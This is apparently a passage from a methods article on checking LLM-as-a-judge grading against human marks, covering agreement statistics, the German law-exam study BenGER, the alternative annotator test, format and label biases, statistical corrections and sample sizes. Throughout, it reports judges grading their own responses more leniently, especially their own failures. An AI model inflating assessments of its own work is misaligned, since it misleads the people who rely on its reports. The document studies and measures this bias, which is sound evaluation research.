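where *M*ᵢ, *M*ᵣ and *M*ₑ are the mean squares, from an analysis of variance, for responses, graders and the remaining error. For Judge A these are 11.4, 2.5 and 0, so the ICC is 11.4 ÷ 12.4 = 0.92. The result depends on how varied the responses are, because a mixture of excellent and terrible ones is easy to sort. In the scale study, the pooled figures concealed much lower ones for assistants' answers.

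**Mean absolute error** is the average size of the gap between the judge's mark and the human one. It doesn't show the direction of the gaps or whether the judge can rank responses. If human graders give nearly all the responses a 7, a judge that always gives 7 will have a tiny error.

A judge should also do better than a simple rule. Züfle and colleagues had people compare pairs of phone calls in which an AI system or a human agent booked or changed a flight. Individual raters agreed with the others on which agent had done the task better in 84.2% of cases. Always choosing the shorter call was right in 65.0% of cases, and the best of the judges, which were all fairly small open models, was right in 64.7%. Without the rule for comparison, 64.7% might have looked like a modest success.

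### A real check: German law exams

In *BenGER*, Nagl, Mayrhofer and colleagues (2026) tested language models on German law exams, which require a long written solution to a case. The judge, GPT-5.4-mini, scored each solution out of 100 points across ten criteria, and 50 was a pass.

The researchers checked the judge on 45 solutions to 15 cases. Each case had one solution by a person, one by a person who could use AI, and one by a model. Three graders used the judge's rubric to mark every solution without knowing its origin. The case's author also marked the solutions, but not blind.

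| | Human-written, with or without AI (30) | Model-written (15) |
|---|---|---|
| Correlation with the blind graders' average | 0.76 | 0.64 |
| Kappa for pass or fail | 0.60 | 0.40 |
| Mean absolute error, out of 100 | 10.8 | 13.1 |

The summary of *BenGER* reports only the correlation of 0.76 and the kappa of 0.60, both for human-written solutions. The benchmark mainly uses the judge to grade models, and the results for model-written solutions were weaker. There were only 15 of those, so the difference could be partly chance.

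On the human-written solutions, the judge's average mark was only 0.01 points below the blind graders', but its mark for a single solution was typically off by about 11 points. Marks that were too high and too low cancelled out, so an average over many solutions could be accurate even though individual marks were wrong by enough to be unfair to a student.

An error of 11 points is less than half the average gap of 23.9 points between the highest and lowest of the three human marks for a solution. The ICC was 0.63 for a single human grader and 0.84 for the average of three. It is therefore more useful to ask whether the judge is any worse than another human grader would be.

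### Could the judge replace a person?

To answer this, Nagl and colleagues used a procedure from Calderon, Reichart and Dror (2025), *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge*. The test leaves out one human grader at a time and compares both that person and the judge with the remaining graders.

Suppose three people give a response 5, 6 and 8, and the judge gives it 6. If we leave out the person who gave 8, the judge's mark is closer than that person's to the remaining marks, 5 and 6, so the judge wins on this response. If we instead leave out the person who gave 6, the judge and that person tie because they gave the same mark, and the tie counts as a win for both. For marks on a scale, closeness is measured by the root mean squared error, which is the square root of the average squared gap to the remaining marks.

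After repeating this for every response, the researcher has two proportions for each person. One is the share of responses on which the judge was at least as close as the person (*ρ*ⱼ), and the other is the share on which the person was at least as close as the judge (*ρ*ₚ). The judge beats that person if a statistical test supports

*ρ*ⱼ > *ρ*ₚ − ε

The winning rate, ω, is the share of human graders the judge beats after a correction for running several tests. The judge passes if ω is at least 0.5.

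The test includes the allowance ε because a judge is much cheaper than a person. Calderon and colleagues set it to 0.1 for crowd workers, 0.15 for skilled graders and 0.2 for experts. With ε at 0.2, a judge can pass even if the experts are closer on 55% of responses and the judge on 45%. A pass therefore means that the judge is an acceptable substitute at its price, not that it is as good as an expert. The test needs at least three people and usually 50 to 100 responses.

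*BenGER* also includes a version that uses a single expert, the author of the case, as the standard. The researchers compared the judge's distance from the expert's mark with each blind grader's distance. The judge beat three of the five blind graders on human-written solutions (ω = 0.60), which was enough to pass, but none of them on model-written solutions (ω = 0).

The ordinary version of the test, with the blind graders as the standard, gave the same result. The researchers also ran it on five other judges. Only Claude Opus 4.7 passed on human-written solutions, and none passed on model-written ones.

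Both the pass and the failures are uncertain, because each grader had marked only 7 to 21 of the solutions in a comparison, far fewer than the test needs. The 95% interval for the winning rate of 0.60 runs from 0.15 to 0.95. Small samples also made it harder for the judge to pass on the model-written solutions. GPT-5.4-mini was closer than one grader on 67% of nine model-written solutions, which did not count as a win, but being closer than another grader on 62% of 21 human-written solutions did. Sample size is not the whole explanation, because a third grader was closer than the judge on 10 of 11 model-written solutions.

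The alternative annotator test can also favour a judge that ranks responses badly. On SummEval, a collection of graded summaries, Mistral 7B's marks correlated with people's at only 0.12, and GPT-4o's at 0.54. Yet Mistral came at least as close to the other graders' marks as a randomly chosen person did in 62% of cases, and GPT-4o in only 48%. Calderon and colleagues attribute this partly to an uneven spread of marks. When most items get the same human mark, a judge can stay close to people by giving that mark almost every time, so it makes sense to report a correlation alongside the test.

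The original test requires the same people to mark every response. Large projects often can't arrange this, and 11 of the 20 datasets that Omar and colleagues collected didn't meet the requirement. Their newer test builds small panels of human marks, replaces one mark in each panel with the judge's, and measures how much agreement within the panels falls. By default, disagreement may grow by at most a tenth. For example, if agreement in the human panels is 0.60, disagreement is 0.40, so the mixed panels need agreement above 0.56.

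With a standard prompt that asked for reasoning first, judges passed in 71 of 201 combinations of judge and dataset. This rose to 95 when each judge used its best prompt, though some of the increase may come from trying several prompts. About 100 responses were often enough for the check. Whether a judge passed depended mainly on the task, so a pass on one task is weak evidence that the judge will pass on another.

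### When the people are wrong

All these measures treat the human marks as the standard, but human graders disagree, sometimes widely. Nagl and colleagues cite a study by Hufeld in which 23 graders marked 15 exams written by beginning law students. On a scale from 0 to 18, the highest and lowest grades for the same exam were 6.47 points apart on average, and only 42% of grades were within a point of the average for that exam.

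Disagreement among human graders limits how closely any judge can match them. If the human average has reliability *r*, a judge that scored every response at its true quality would correlate with that average at about √*r*. For the three blind graders in *BenGER*, that is √0.84, or 0.92. With only one grader per solution, it would be √0.63, or 0.79, and the judge's 0.76 would look almost perfect. Collecting more human marks per response therefore raises this limit and gives a fairer picture of the judge.

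Reliability reflects only the errors that differ between graders. If the human graders all prefer long answers, they will agree with one another, and a judge with the same preference will look accurate.

A stated author may also bias human graders. If they mark a response down because it is headed "AI-generated Response", an unbiased judge will look too lenient. If the judge has the same bias, the two sets of scores will agree and the check won't reveal it. Removing the names helps, although graders may still guess the author from the style. Researchers can measure the effect in people as they do in judges, by showing different graders the same response under different labels.

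The judge may also be right where the graders are wrong. If the graders believe the Berlin Wall fell in 1991 and give the answer from the earlier example a 9, a judge that uses the right date and gives it a 5 will seem four points too harsh. If Dev and colleagues had used their nonexpert graders as the standard instead of experts, their best judge's correct grades could have been counted as errors.

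The alternative annotator test doesn't solve this. Calderon and colleagues prove that, for marks on a scale, the best possible judge under their test always gives the average of the human marks. A judge can therefore only lower its score by using information that none of the human graders have. Where a program can test the answer, as with the code patches, the test results are a better standard than human opinion. Otherwise, an expert can re-examine the responses where the judge's marks and the human marks differ most, without knowing which mark came from the judge.

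### Why a good result may not carry over

Even with excellent human marks, a check applies only to the conditions in which the judge graded.

Format is the simplest example. *BenGER* gave the judge each solution inside the grading request, along with the case and a model answer, so its results apply to direct grading. Suppose people give the Berlin Wall answer an average of 5.6. Their mark is the same for both formats, since they never see the answer laid out as turns. The judge's average was 5.4 in direct grading, 0.2 too low, and 6.4 in history grading, 0.8 too high. A researcher who checks the judge with direct grading and then uses it with history grading will miss the error in history grading.

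The two errors differ by 1.0, which is the format shift. The human mark cancels out of this difference, so a researcher can measure the shift without human graders. The researcher needs human graders to find out which format gives the more accurate mark.

A check can also miss a bias if it uses only responses the judge didn't write, as the code tests showed. It therefore has to include the judge's own responses and report the results for them separately.

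Averaging over human and model authors can also hide a large difference. In *BenGER*, Gemini 3.1 Pro's marks averaged 6.8 points above the blind graders' on human-written solutions, 18.2 points above on model-written ones, and 10.6 points above over all 45 solutions. Subtracting 10.6 from every mark would leave the model-written solutions 7.6 points too high and the human-written ones 3.8 points too low. GPT-5.4-mini's marks had almost no average offset for either group.

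A high level of agreement doesn't rule out such a bias. As an extreme example, suppose two assistants are equally good, and people's marks for each have a standard deviation of 1.5. A judge copies the human marks exactly, except that it adds 0.4 to every response by the first assistant. Its marks have a correlation of 0.99 with the human marks. But with 1,000 responses from each assistant, the standard error of the difference between their average marks is only 0.07, so the judge's marks will show a highly significant lead for the first assistant even though the two are equally good.

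Researchers often report high agreement between a judge and people, then run significance tests on the judge's marks alone. In a large set of simulations, Arawjo's *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026) found that this practice raises the risk of a false finding when the judge is biased. The risk was highest at a weighted kappa or ICC of about 0.80 to 0.90, which many researchers would call almost perfect agreement, and returned to the normal 5% only above 0.99. A likely reason is that even a small bias becomes statistically significant when the judge's marks have little random noise.

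For yes-or-no verdicts, higher agreement lowered the risk, but even at a kappa of 0.81, about 37% of tests could still produce false findings. These figures depend on the biases Arawjo chose to simulate, so they don't predict the error rate of any particular judge.

### Separating the causes with a regression

A regression can estimate these biases together. Dubois, Coppock and colleagues (2025), in *Skewed Score*, propose this for model graders, with terms for who graded the response and who wrote it. An interaction between the two shows whether a judge favours its own output more than people do. A researcher can add the format in the same way:

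expected mark = *b*₀ + *b*₁(own) + *b*₂(judge) + *b*₃(judge × own) + *b*₄(history) + *b*₅(history × own)

Each word in brackets is 1 if it applies and 0 if it doesn't. "Own" means the judge wrote the response, "judge" means the mark comes from the judge rather than a person, and "history" means the judge gave the mark in history grading.

The four invented averages for the two Berlin Wall answers can serve as an example. They were 5.4 and 6.4 for the judge's own answer, quoted and in its own turn, and 5.2 and 5.6 for the foreign one. If people give both answers 5.6, the terms are:

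| Term | What it measures | Value |
|---|---|---|
| *b*₀ | People's mark for the foreign response | 5.6 |
| *b*₁ | How much better people find the judge's own response | 0.0 |
| *b*₂ | The judge's severity towards a quoted foreign response | −0.4 |
| *b*₃ | Extra marks for its own response when quoted (self-preference) | +0.2 |
| *b*₄ | Format shift for the foreign response | +0.4 |
| *b*₅ | Extra format shift for its own response | +0.6 |

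A check with direct grading would show that the judge is slightly strict, by 0.2 or 0.4 points. A check with history grading but only foreign responses would show that the judge's average is right, because the severity of −0.4 and the format shift of +0.4 cancel. Neither check would show that the judge grades its own response 0.8 points too high in history grading.

To estimate a label effect, the regression needs one more term for the authorship label in the request, and the experimenter must vary that label separately from the real author. If every response the judge wrote is also labeled "your own", no regression can separate the effect of the label from the effect of real authorship.

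The equation above treats marks as ordinary numbers, which is easy to read but not quite right for a scale that stops at 10. Dubois and colleagues use an ordered logistic model instead. It assumes a hidden continuous score φ and a series of cut-points that divide it into marks:

log-odds of a mark of *j* or less = *c*ⱼ − φ

The terms for judge, author and format then add to φ, and the data determine the cut-points *c*ⱼ. Adding 0.5 to φ raises a response's chance of getting 8 or more from 50% to 62%, but only from 95% to 97% if the chance is already high.

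The ordered model therefore partly accounts for the limited room at the top of the scale, which complicated the code test results. But it can't recover the lost information if nearly every working patch gets a 10 in both formats.

The examples in *Skewed Score* use simulated data, so they show how to fit and read the model but not how large the biases are. The model is Bayesian and gives a range of plausible values for each term. With few human marks, these ranges will be wide, especially for the interactions.

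### Correcting an average with a small human sample

If a judge is biased in a way that people can measure, a researcher can subtract the bias from its average. The judge marks a large set of responses, and people mark a small random sample as well. Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*, compare several ways of combining the two. The simplest, called prediction-powered inference, is

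corrected average = judge's average − (1 ÷ *m*) × Σ (judge's mark − human mark)

where the sum runs over the *m* responses that people also marked. Chen, Lu and colleagues work with yes-or-no verdicts, but the same subtraction works for marks out of ten.

Suppose that a judge's average over 1,000 responses is 7.4. People and the judge both mark another 50, and the judge is 0.6 higher on average. The corrected average is 7.4 − 0.6 = 6.8. If the marks have a standard deviation of 1.5 and the gaps between judge and people have one of 1.0, the standard error is

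√(1.5² ÷ 1,000 + 1.0² ÷ 50) = 0.15

The 50 human marks alone would give a standard error of 0.21. In this case, the judge makes the human sample about twice as informative.

If the judge's marks are mostly noise, the correction can be less precise than the human marks alone. A refined version, PPI++, avoids this by giving the judge less weight when it tracks people poorly. Arawjo estimates how many human marks the result is worth with

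effective sample = *m* ÷ (1 − *ρ*²(1 − *m* ÷ *N*))

where *ρ* is the correlation between the judge and people, and *N* is the total number of responses. In the example, *ρ* is 0.78 and *N* is 1,050, so 50 human marks are worth about 118.

Arawjo recommends a *ρ*² of at least 0.4 and considers a judge below 0.2 not worth using. GPT-5.4-mini's *ρ*² in *BenGER* was 0.58 on human-written solutions and 0.41 on model-written ones. Arawjo also advises at least 30 human marks for every condition compared. The sample must be random, and nobody should have used it to tune the judge's prompt. Otherwise the judge will look more accurate on those responses than it is on the rest.

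The correction applies only to averages. It can't fix individual marks or improve the ranking of the responses, so it wouldn't help with Judge B's main fault.

#### Corrections that make things worse

For pass-or-fail verdicts, Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, use a different formula. It relies on the judge's sensitivity, the share of good responses that it passes, and its specificity, the share of bad responses that it fails:

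corrected pass rate = (judge's pass rate + specificity − 1) ÷ (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

If a judge with a sensitivity of 0.9 and a specificity of 0.7 passes 60% of an assistant's responses, the corrected pass rate is 0.3 ÷ 0.6 = 50%.

Measuring sensitivity and specificity once and using them for every author saves a lot of human work but can give wrong results, as Fiedler (2026) shows in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*. Suppose that half of the judge's own responses are also good, but its specificity for them is only 0.5 because it is lenient towards its own failures. It then passes 70% of them. With the specificity of 0.7 from the other assistant, the formula gives 0.4 ÷ 0.6 = 67%. The correction therefore widens the gap between two equally good authors from 10 points to 17.

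The formula enlarges the error because it divides by Youden's J, which is sensitivity + specificity − 1. The worse the judge, the smaller J is and the more the formula magnifies any difference between authors.

Fiedler found such differences in real data. Mistral Large and Gemma 4 31B judged answers by Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B to biology questions with known answers. Mistral Large's J was 0.09 for Gemma 3's answers and 0.38 for Qwen's, and Gemma 4 31B's J was 0.18 and 0.53. A preference for models in the same family can't fully explain the gaps, since Mistral Large is unrelated to either answering model and its gap was nearly as large. In one comparison, using the shared correction put the wrong model ahead with high confidence.

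It is safer to have people mark a separate sample for each author and for each format. In the Berlin Wall example, direct grading gave a mark 0.2 below the human mark of 5.6. A researcher who used that gap to correct the mark from history grading would raise it from 6.4 to 6.6, further from the human mark.

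## How should a grading run be designed so that the format does not decide the result?

The design depends on what the marks are for. To compare assistants, a researcher should quote each exchange in a fresh conversation and hide the author. Every response then reaches the judge in the same format, so the format can't favour one assistant. To study how a model assesses its own work, the researcher needs to place the conversation in the history, so that the model grades the response as its own earlier turn. Grading the same responses as quoted exchanges serves as the control.

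Mixing the two purposes makes the results hard to interpret. Suppose a developer asks two assistants to rate their own work in a follow-up message and ranks the assistants by average mark. The ranking then depends on the quality of the work, how severe each assistant is as a judge and how lenient it is towards its own turn, and the developer can't tell from the marks alone how much each factor contributed.

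Even when grading takes place in a fresh conversation, the designer must choose what the judge reads. *The Elephant-Goldfish Model for software design review* (2026) covers 47 software designs, each with three decisions missing from the document. A fresh reviewer that also received the conversation behind the design found about one more of the three missing decisions per document, and did about as well as other reviewers on faults visible in the document itself. Extra context did not help in Song's test with planted errors, where fresh reviews of the text alone scored 28.6% and fresh reviews that also included the original request scored 23.8% (p = 0.057). A reasonable rule is to quote whatever the rubric refers to. Judging factual correctness may require only the question and the answer, but judging helpfulness also requires the user's earlier instructions.

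### A paired format test

A researcher can measure how much the format matters for a particular judge by having it mark every response in both formats.

1. Collect the judge's own responses and foreign responses to the same questions, as in the two-by-two design. Sort them into good and bad by a standard outside the judge, such as software tests or blind human marks.
2. Write one rubric and one wording of the request for both formats. Keep the system prompt the same, and quote the whole conversation in direct grading.
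3. Grade each response in two separate conversations, one per format, so that the judge never has an earlier mark in its context.
4. Shuffle all the requests into one random order.
5. For each response, subtract the direct mark from the history mark.
6. Report the average difference with its interval, overall and for each group of responses.

The outside standard in step 1 prevents chance variation in the marks from looking like an effect of format. Suppose the judge's marks for a response vary between 5 and 7, with an average of 6, and the response happens to get a 5 in direct grading. If the researcher classes it as bad because of that mark, its next mark will still be 6 on average, and the change of format will seem to have raised it by a point.

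Sending the requests in random order protects against changes in the judge during the run. If all the direct requests go out on Monday and all the follow-ups on Tuesday, an update to the model on Monday night will look like an effect of the format. Popov fixed a random order in advance and later found that the service had split the Gemini calls between two routes, which made no detectable difference.

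Some replies will contain no mark and need careful handling. Song (2026), in *When Does a Second Model Help?*, found that 14 failed calls had been counted as reviews with no findings, eight of them from one of the ten conditions. In a paired test, the researcher should keep only responses with a mark in both formats and report how many had no mark in each format.

The 95% interval for the average shift is

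average shift ± 1.96 × *s* ÷ √*n*

where *s* is the standard deviation of the differences and *n* is the number of responses. With an average of 0.30, an *s* of 1.5 and 263 responses, the interval runs from 0.12 to 0.48.

The researcher should decide beforehand which shifts are too small to matter, for example anything under 0.2, because an interval that includes zero doesn't prove that the format is harmless. An interval from −0.15 to +0.15 then shows that the format makes no practical difference, while one from −0.4 to +0.5 is too wide to tell. Dubois and colleagues recommend this approach for comparing model graders with people, and call the range of negligible effects a region of practical equivalence.

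The overall average can also hide the most important result, as these invented shifts show:

| | Good responses | Bad responses |
|---|---|---|
| Own | +0.1 | +1.5 |
| Foreign | 0.0 | +0.2 |

If the four groups are equally large, the average shift is +0.45, which doesn't describe any of them. The judge is very lenient towards its own failures and almost unaffected by the format otherwise.

### How many responses the test needs

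Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, gives a formula for comparing two models on the same questions, and it works equally well for comparing two formats on the same responses. In its simplest form,

*n* = (*z*₁ + *z*₂)² × *s*² ÷ δ²

Here δ is the smallest shift worth detecting. For a test at the 5% level, *z*₁ is 1.96. For 90% power, meaning that nine out of ten such tests would detect a real shift of that size, *z*₂ is 1.28. To detect a shift of 0.3 when the differences have a standard deviation of 1.5, the researcher needs

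*n* = (1.96 + 1.28)² × 1.5² ÷ 0.3² ≈ 263 responses

With one call per format, that is 526 calls. Detecting a shift of 0.15 would take four times as many responses.

Grading the same responses in both formats greatly reduces the number of responses needed. The differences between paired marks could have a standard deviation of 1.5 if, for instance, the marks had a standard deviation of 2 in each format and a correlation of 0.72 between formats. If the researcher used different responses in the two formats, that correlation would no longer help, and each format would need 934 responses.

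The 263 responses are enough to estimate one average. Estimating the average for the judge's own bad responses with the same precision requires 263 of those. Showing that two groups have different shifts requires more, because both averages are noisy. Detecting a difference of 0.3 between the shift for the judge's own responses and the shift for responses it did not write requires about 526 of each.

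The value of *s* has to come from a pilot, ideally with the same judge. Popov planned a study using a pilot with a different, free model, whose marks were much noisier than those of the study's three judges.

### Why repeated calls can't replace more responses

It is tempting to take 20 responses and grade each of them 50 times. This removes most of the random variation between calls, but the format shift also varies from one response to another, and repeated calls don't reduce that variation. Miller's full formula separates the two. With *K* calls per response in each format,

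*s*² = ω² + (σ₁² + σ₂²) ÷ *K*

where ω² is the variance of the true shift across responses, and σ₁² and σ₂² are the variances of single calls in the two formats.

Suppose that single calls have a standard deviation of 0.7, as in the earlier example. The two formats then contribute 0.49 each to the total variance of 2.25, and the remaining 1.27 comes from the responses. To detect a shift of 0.3 with 90% power, the researcher needs:

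| Calls per response in each format | Responses | Total calls |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 263 | 526 |
| 2 | 206 | 824 |
| 5 | 172 | 1,720 |
| Unlimited | 149 | Unlimited |

With only ten responses, the standard error can't fall below √(1.27 ÷ 10), or 0.36, however many times the judge grades each one. That is larger than the shift the researcher wants to detect.

Repeated calls are more useful when responses are scarce or calls are very noisy. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, found that when two models are compared on a benchmark, the noise from repeated answers is usually larger than the noise from the choice of questions, so averaging several answers helps a lot. Averaging helps less with some current judges, which vary much less from call to call. Setting the temperature to zero isn't a good substitute for averaging. Miller advises against it because it can turn the randomness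 between calls into larger differences between questions, which more calls can't remove.

Popov twice estimated how much of the label effect is the same for every text, and the estimate based on more texts was much more precise. With four texts and 152 repeats, the 95% interval for Claude Sonnet 5.5 ran from 9.5% to 87.7%, which is too wide to be informative. With 90 texts and 12 repeats, it ran from 12.9% to 26.2%. The second study also had more than twice as many marks per judge, but that alone would have narrowed the interval far less.

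Related responses cause a milder form of the same problem. If a test has several responses to each question, their shifts are likely to be similar, so each one adds less information than a response to a new question would. *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation* (2026) multiplies the required sample by a design effect,

design effect = 1 + (*m* − 1) × ICC

where *m* is the number of responses per question and the ICC here measures how similar the differences are within a question. With four responses per question and an ICC of 0.2, the design effect is 1.6, and the 263 responses become 421.

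The effect can be much larger. *Code-Anchored Review Feedback Improves Correctness and Lowers Hosted Editing Cost* (2026) describes a test of 36 coding tasks, each repeated 13 times, with design effects from 2.4 to 12.4. At 12.4, the 13 repeats gave hardly more information than one. The researchers had planned their sample as if the pairs were independent, so they had to treat the task as the unit of analysis and drop their original power calculation. Software such as the Python library *evalci* (2026) can do both the power calculation and the correction for related items.

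### Remedies and what they cost

| Remedy | What it might remove | Extra cost |
|---|---|---|
| Fresh context | Leniency towards the judge's own turn | Rereading the conversation at full price |
| Removing names | Label effects | Almost none |
| Telling the judge to be objective | Any bias the judge can control | Almost none |
| More reasoning | Mistakes from hasty grading | More output tokens |
| Judges from several developers | Self-preference and the quirks of one judge | A full run for each judge |
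| Subtracting a measured shift | The average format shift | A paired test |

**A fresh context** has the most direct evidence, from the code tests by Khullar and colleagues, though Song's comparison of fresh and same-session reviews found no clear advantage. A fresh context doesn't remove self-preference. The extra cost matters for long coding sessions but is only a fraction of a cent per short chat exchange.

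Removing author labels takes almost no effort, but Chae and colleagues leave open whether it reliably prevents bias in every setting, because a judge may still infer the author from the style. Popov recommends scrambling filenames and other metadata, but notes that watermarks and models' favourite words are harder to remove. A response may also name its author, for example in a greeting. A researcher who edits such a line should make the same edit in both formats and report it.

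**Telling the judge to be objective** changed little when Khullar and colleagues tried it in direct grading. They didn't try it in history grading, so their study doesn't show whether it would help there. More specific instructions can work. In *The Judge Can Debias Itself* (2026), naming and describing authority bias in the prompt raised a Gemma 4 judge's accuracy on tests of that bias from 0.510 to 0.748. Having the judge criticise its first verdict and then judge again helped in more cases, but it takes extra calls.

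Telling a judge to ignore something can also make it less discerning. In *Debiasing as a Measurement Intervention*, Zhao, Wang and Chen (2026) gave judges pairs of answers with the same correct conclusion. One answer had complete supporting reasoning, while the other lacked a step but displayed citations. Two people both preferred the complete answer in 91 of 100 pairs. As the instructions to disregard citations became stricter, judges increasingly declared a tie. At the second-strictest level, Claude Sonnet 4.6 chose the complete answer in 71.5% of cases. At the strictest level, included as a stress test, GPT-5.5 chose it in 2%.

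Removing the citations before judging worked much better. GPT-5.5, Claude and DeepSeek then chose the better answer in 97% to 100% of cases, at 5.3 to 5.9 times the cost. Part of that success may come from the extra call, which also listed missing steps and so did some of the judging. These were pairwise verdicts about citations, but they suggest that deleting an author's name is safer than telling the judge to ignore it.

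More reasoning can improve a judge without making it less lenient towards itself. In *Judging the Judges*, Soumik (2026) found that step-by-step reasoning raised Claude Sonnet 4's agreement with people by 7.3 percentage points in pairwise comparisons. Khullar and colleagues gave the same model more room to reason and found no consistent reduction in its self-attribution bias. Soumik also found that the best remedy differed between judges, so one that helps one judge may not help another.

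**Judges from several developers** still share many of their mistakes. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, had nine models from seven families label how pairs of sentences relate. Their errors had an average correlation of 0.391, so the number of independent votes was

9 ÷ (1 + 8 × 0.391) ≈ 2.2

With that correlation, even an unlimited number of judges would be worth only about 2.6 votes. The best single judge did about as well as the panel on one dataset and better on two others, by 6.5 and 2.5 percentage points. This comparison slightly favours the single judge, because nobody knows which judge is best until people have labelled the items. Qwen3-32B was best on one dataset and Claude Sonnet 4.5 on another.

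A second judge can still be worth paying for if it is strong. In Song's test with planted errors, one review by the author model plus one by GPT-5.4 found 56.7% of the errors, while two reviews by the author model found 42.7%. Two reviews by GPT-5.4 did not do significantly worse than the mixed pair, so GPT-5.4's ability may explain the gain just as well as its independence does. Gemini 2.5 Flash, a lighter model, did no better than the author model. For ranking assistants, one capable judge unrelated to any of them is probably a better use of money than a large panel that includes models related to them.

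### Why subtracting a constant fails

Suppose a judge is lenient only towards its bad responses, and a paired test with invented marks gives the following results:

| | Direct grading | History grading | History grading minus 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good responses | 9, 8, 8, 7 | 9, 8, 8, 7 | 8, 7, 7, 6 |
| Bad responses | 5, 4, 3, 2 | 7, 6, 5, 4 | 6, 5, 4, 3 |

The average shift is +1, so the researcher subtracts 1 from every mark in history grading. The overall average now matches that of direct grading, but each good response is marked a point too low and each bad one a point too high. The best bad response still ties with the worst good one, because subtracting a constant from every mark doesn't change their order.

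With a cut-off of 7, the correction rejects the one bad response that would have passed, but it also rejects a good one. To correct the marks properly, the researcher would have to subtract 2 from only the bad responses, which requires knowing in advance which ones are bad.

Subtracting the constant doesn't correct comparisons between assistants either. Suppose 80% of one assistant's responses are good and 20% of another's are, with the average marks from the table and the same leniency for both. Direct grading gives them 7.1 and 4.4, a gap of 2.7. History grading gives them 7.5 and 6.0, a gap of 1.5. Subtracting 1 from both history marks doesn't change that gap, so the weaker assistant still looks much closer to the stronger one than it should.

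Corrections for other biases have a similar weakness because those biases can also vary with the material, as Popov's label effects did from text to text. *Mitigating Scoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge via Random Number Generation* (2026) asks a judge for random numbers to measure which ones it favours, then adjusts the judge's marks. The adjustment usually helped with summaries and sentence comparisons but not enough on a task about LLM alignment, and the bias depended on the task.

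A measured shift is most useful as a warning. If it is large or uneven, regrading the responses in fresh conversations is more reliable than adjusting the marks.

### What to report

So that others can interpret the marks, a report should state:

- **The judge's exact version and settings**, including the temperature, the reasoning effort and the dates of the run. Chae and colleagues list dated versions for most of their judges. Song recorded only the model names in the requests, so nobody can confirm which versions the providers actually ran.
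- **The complete layout of the messages**, with the role of every turn, the system prompt, the delimiters and any earlier reasoning or marks in the context. The report should also name the service or tool that delivered the request, since the delivery method changed the marks in Popov's informal check.
- **The scale and the full rubric**, along with the method for turning the reply into a number, such as a single sampled mark, an average or an expected score.
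- **What the request revealed about the author**, including headings and filenames, and whether the judge or a related model wrote any of the responses.
- **The number of responses, questions and calls**, with the number of missing marks in each format. Wang also recommends stating which noise an error bar covers. An interval based only on repeated calls describes those particular responses and will be too narrow for a claim about responses in general.
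- **The human check**, including who marked the responses, how many they marked and how well they agreed with one another. The results should be separate for own and foreign responses, and the judge's marks in the check should come from the same format as the marks in the report.
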